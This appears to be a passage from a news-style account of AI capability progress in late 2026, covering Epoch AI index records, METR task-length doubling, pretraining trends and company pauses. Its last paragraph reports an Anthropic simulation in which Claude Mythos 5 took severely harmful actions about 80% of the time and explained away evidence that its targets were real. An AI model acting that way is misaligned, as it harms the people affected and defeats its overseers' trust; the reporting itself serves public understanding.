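OpenAI's delay was short. GPT-6 Astra was out by early November, when it held the record on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record from 169 to 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). Five points is about four months of progress at the average rate since September 2024. By 17 November, OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

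METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. On 20 November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At the reported doubling rate, task length would have slightly more than doubled since OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach.

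The pauses may still have had some effect despite these figures. Companies had done much of the work on the November models before July, and without the pauses those models might have been stronger or come out sooner. Four months is also a short time to change an industry, and even the modest nuclear conventions that followed Chernobyl took five months.

But OpenAI's pause may have missed an important source of the acceleration. The pause covered reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not mention pausing pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's records that prediction errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

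Safety has also improved, though it is hard to say by how much. In Anthropic's simulation of parts of the summer's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training helped, but it could not find a single reason why Mythos 5 had explained away evidence that its targets were real. It published the results on 9 September and released its next generation of models on 9 November.
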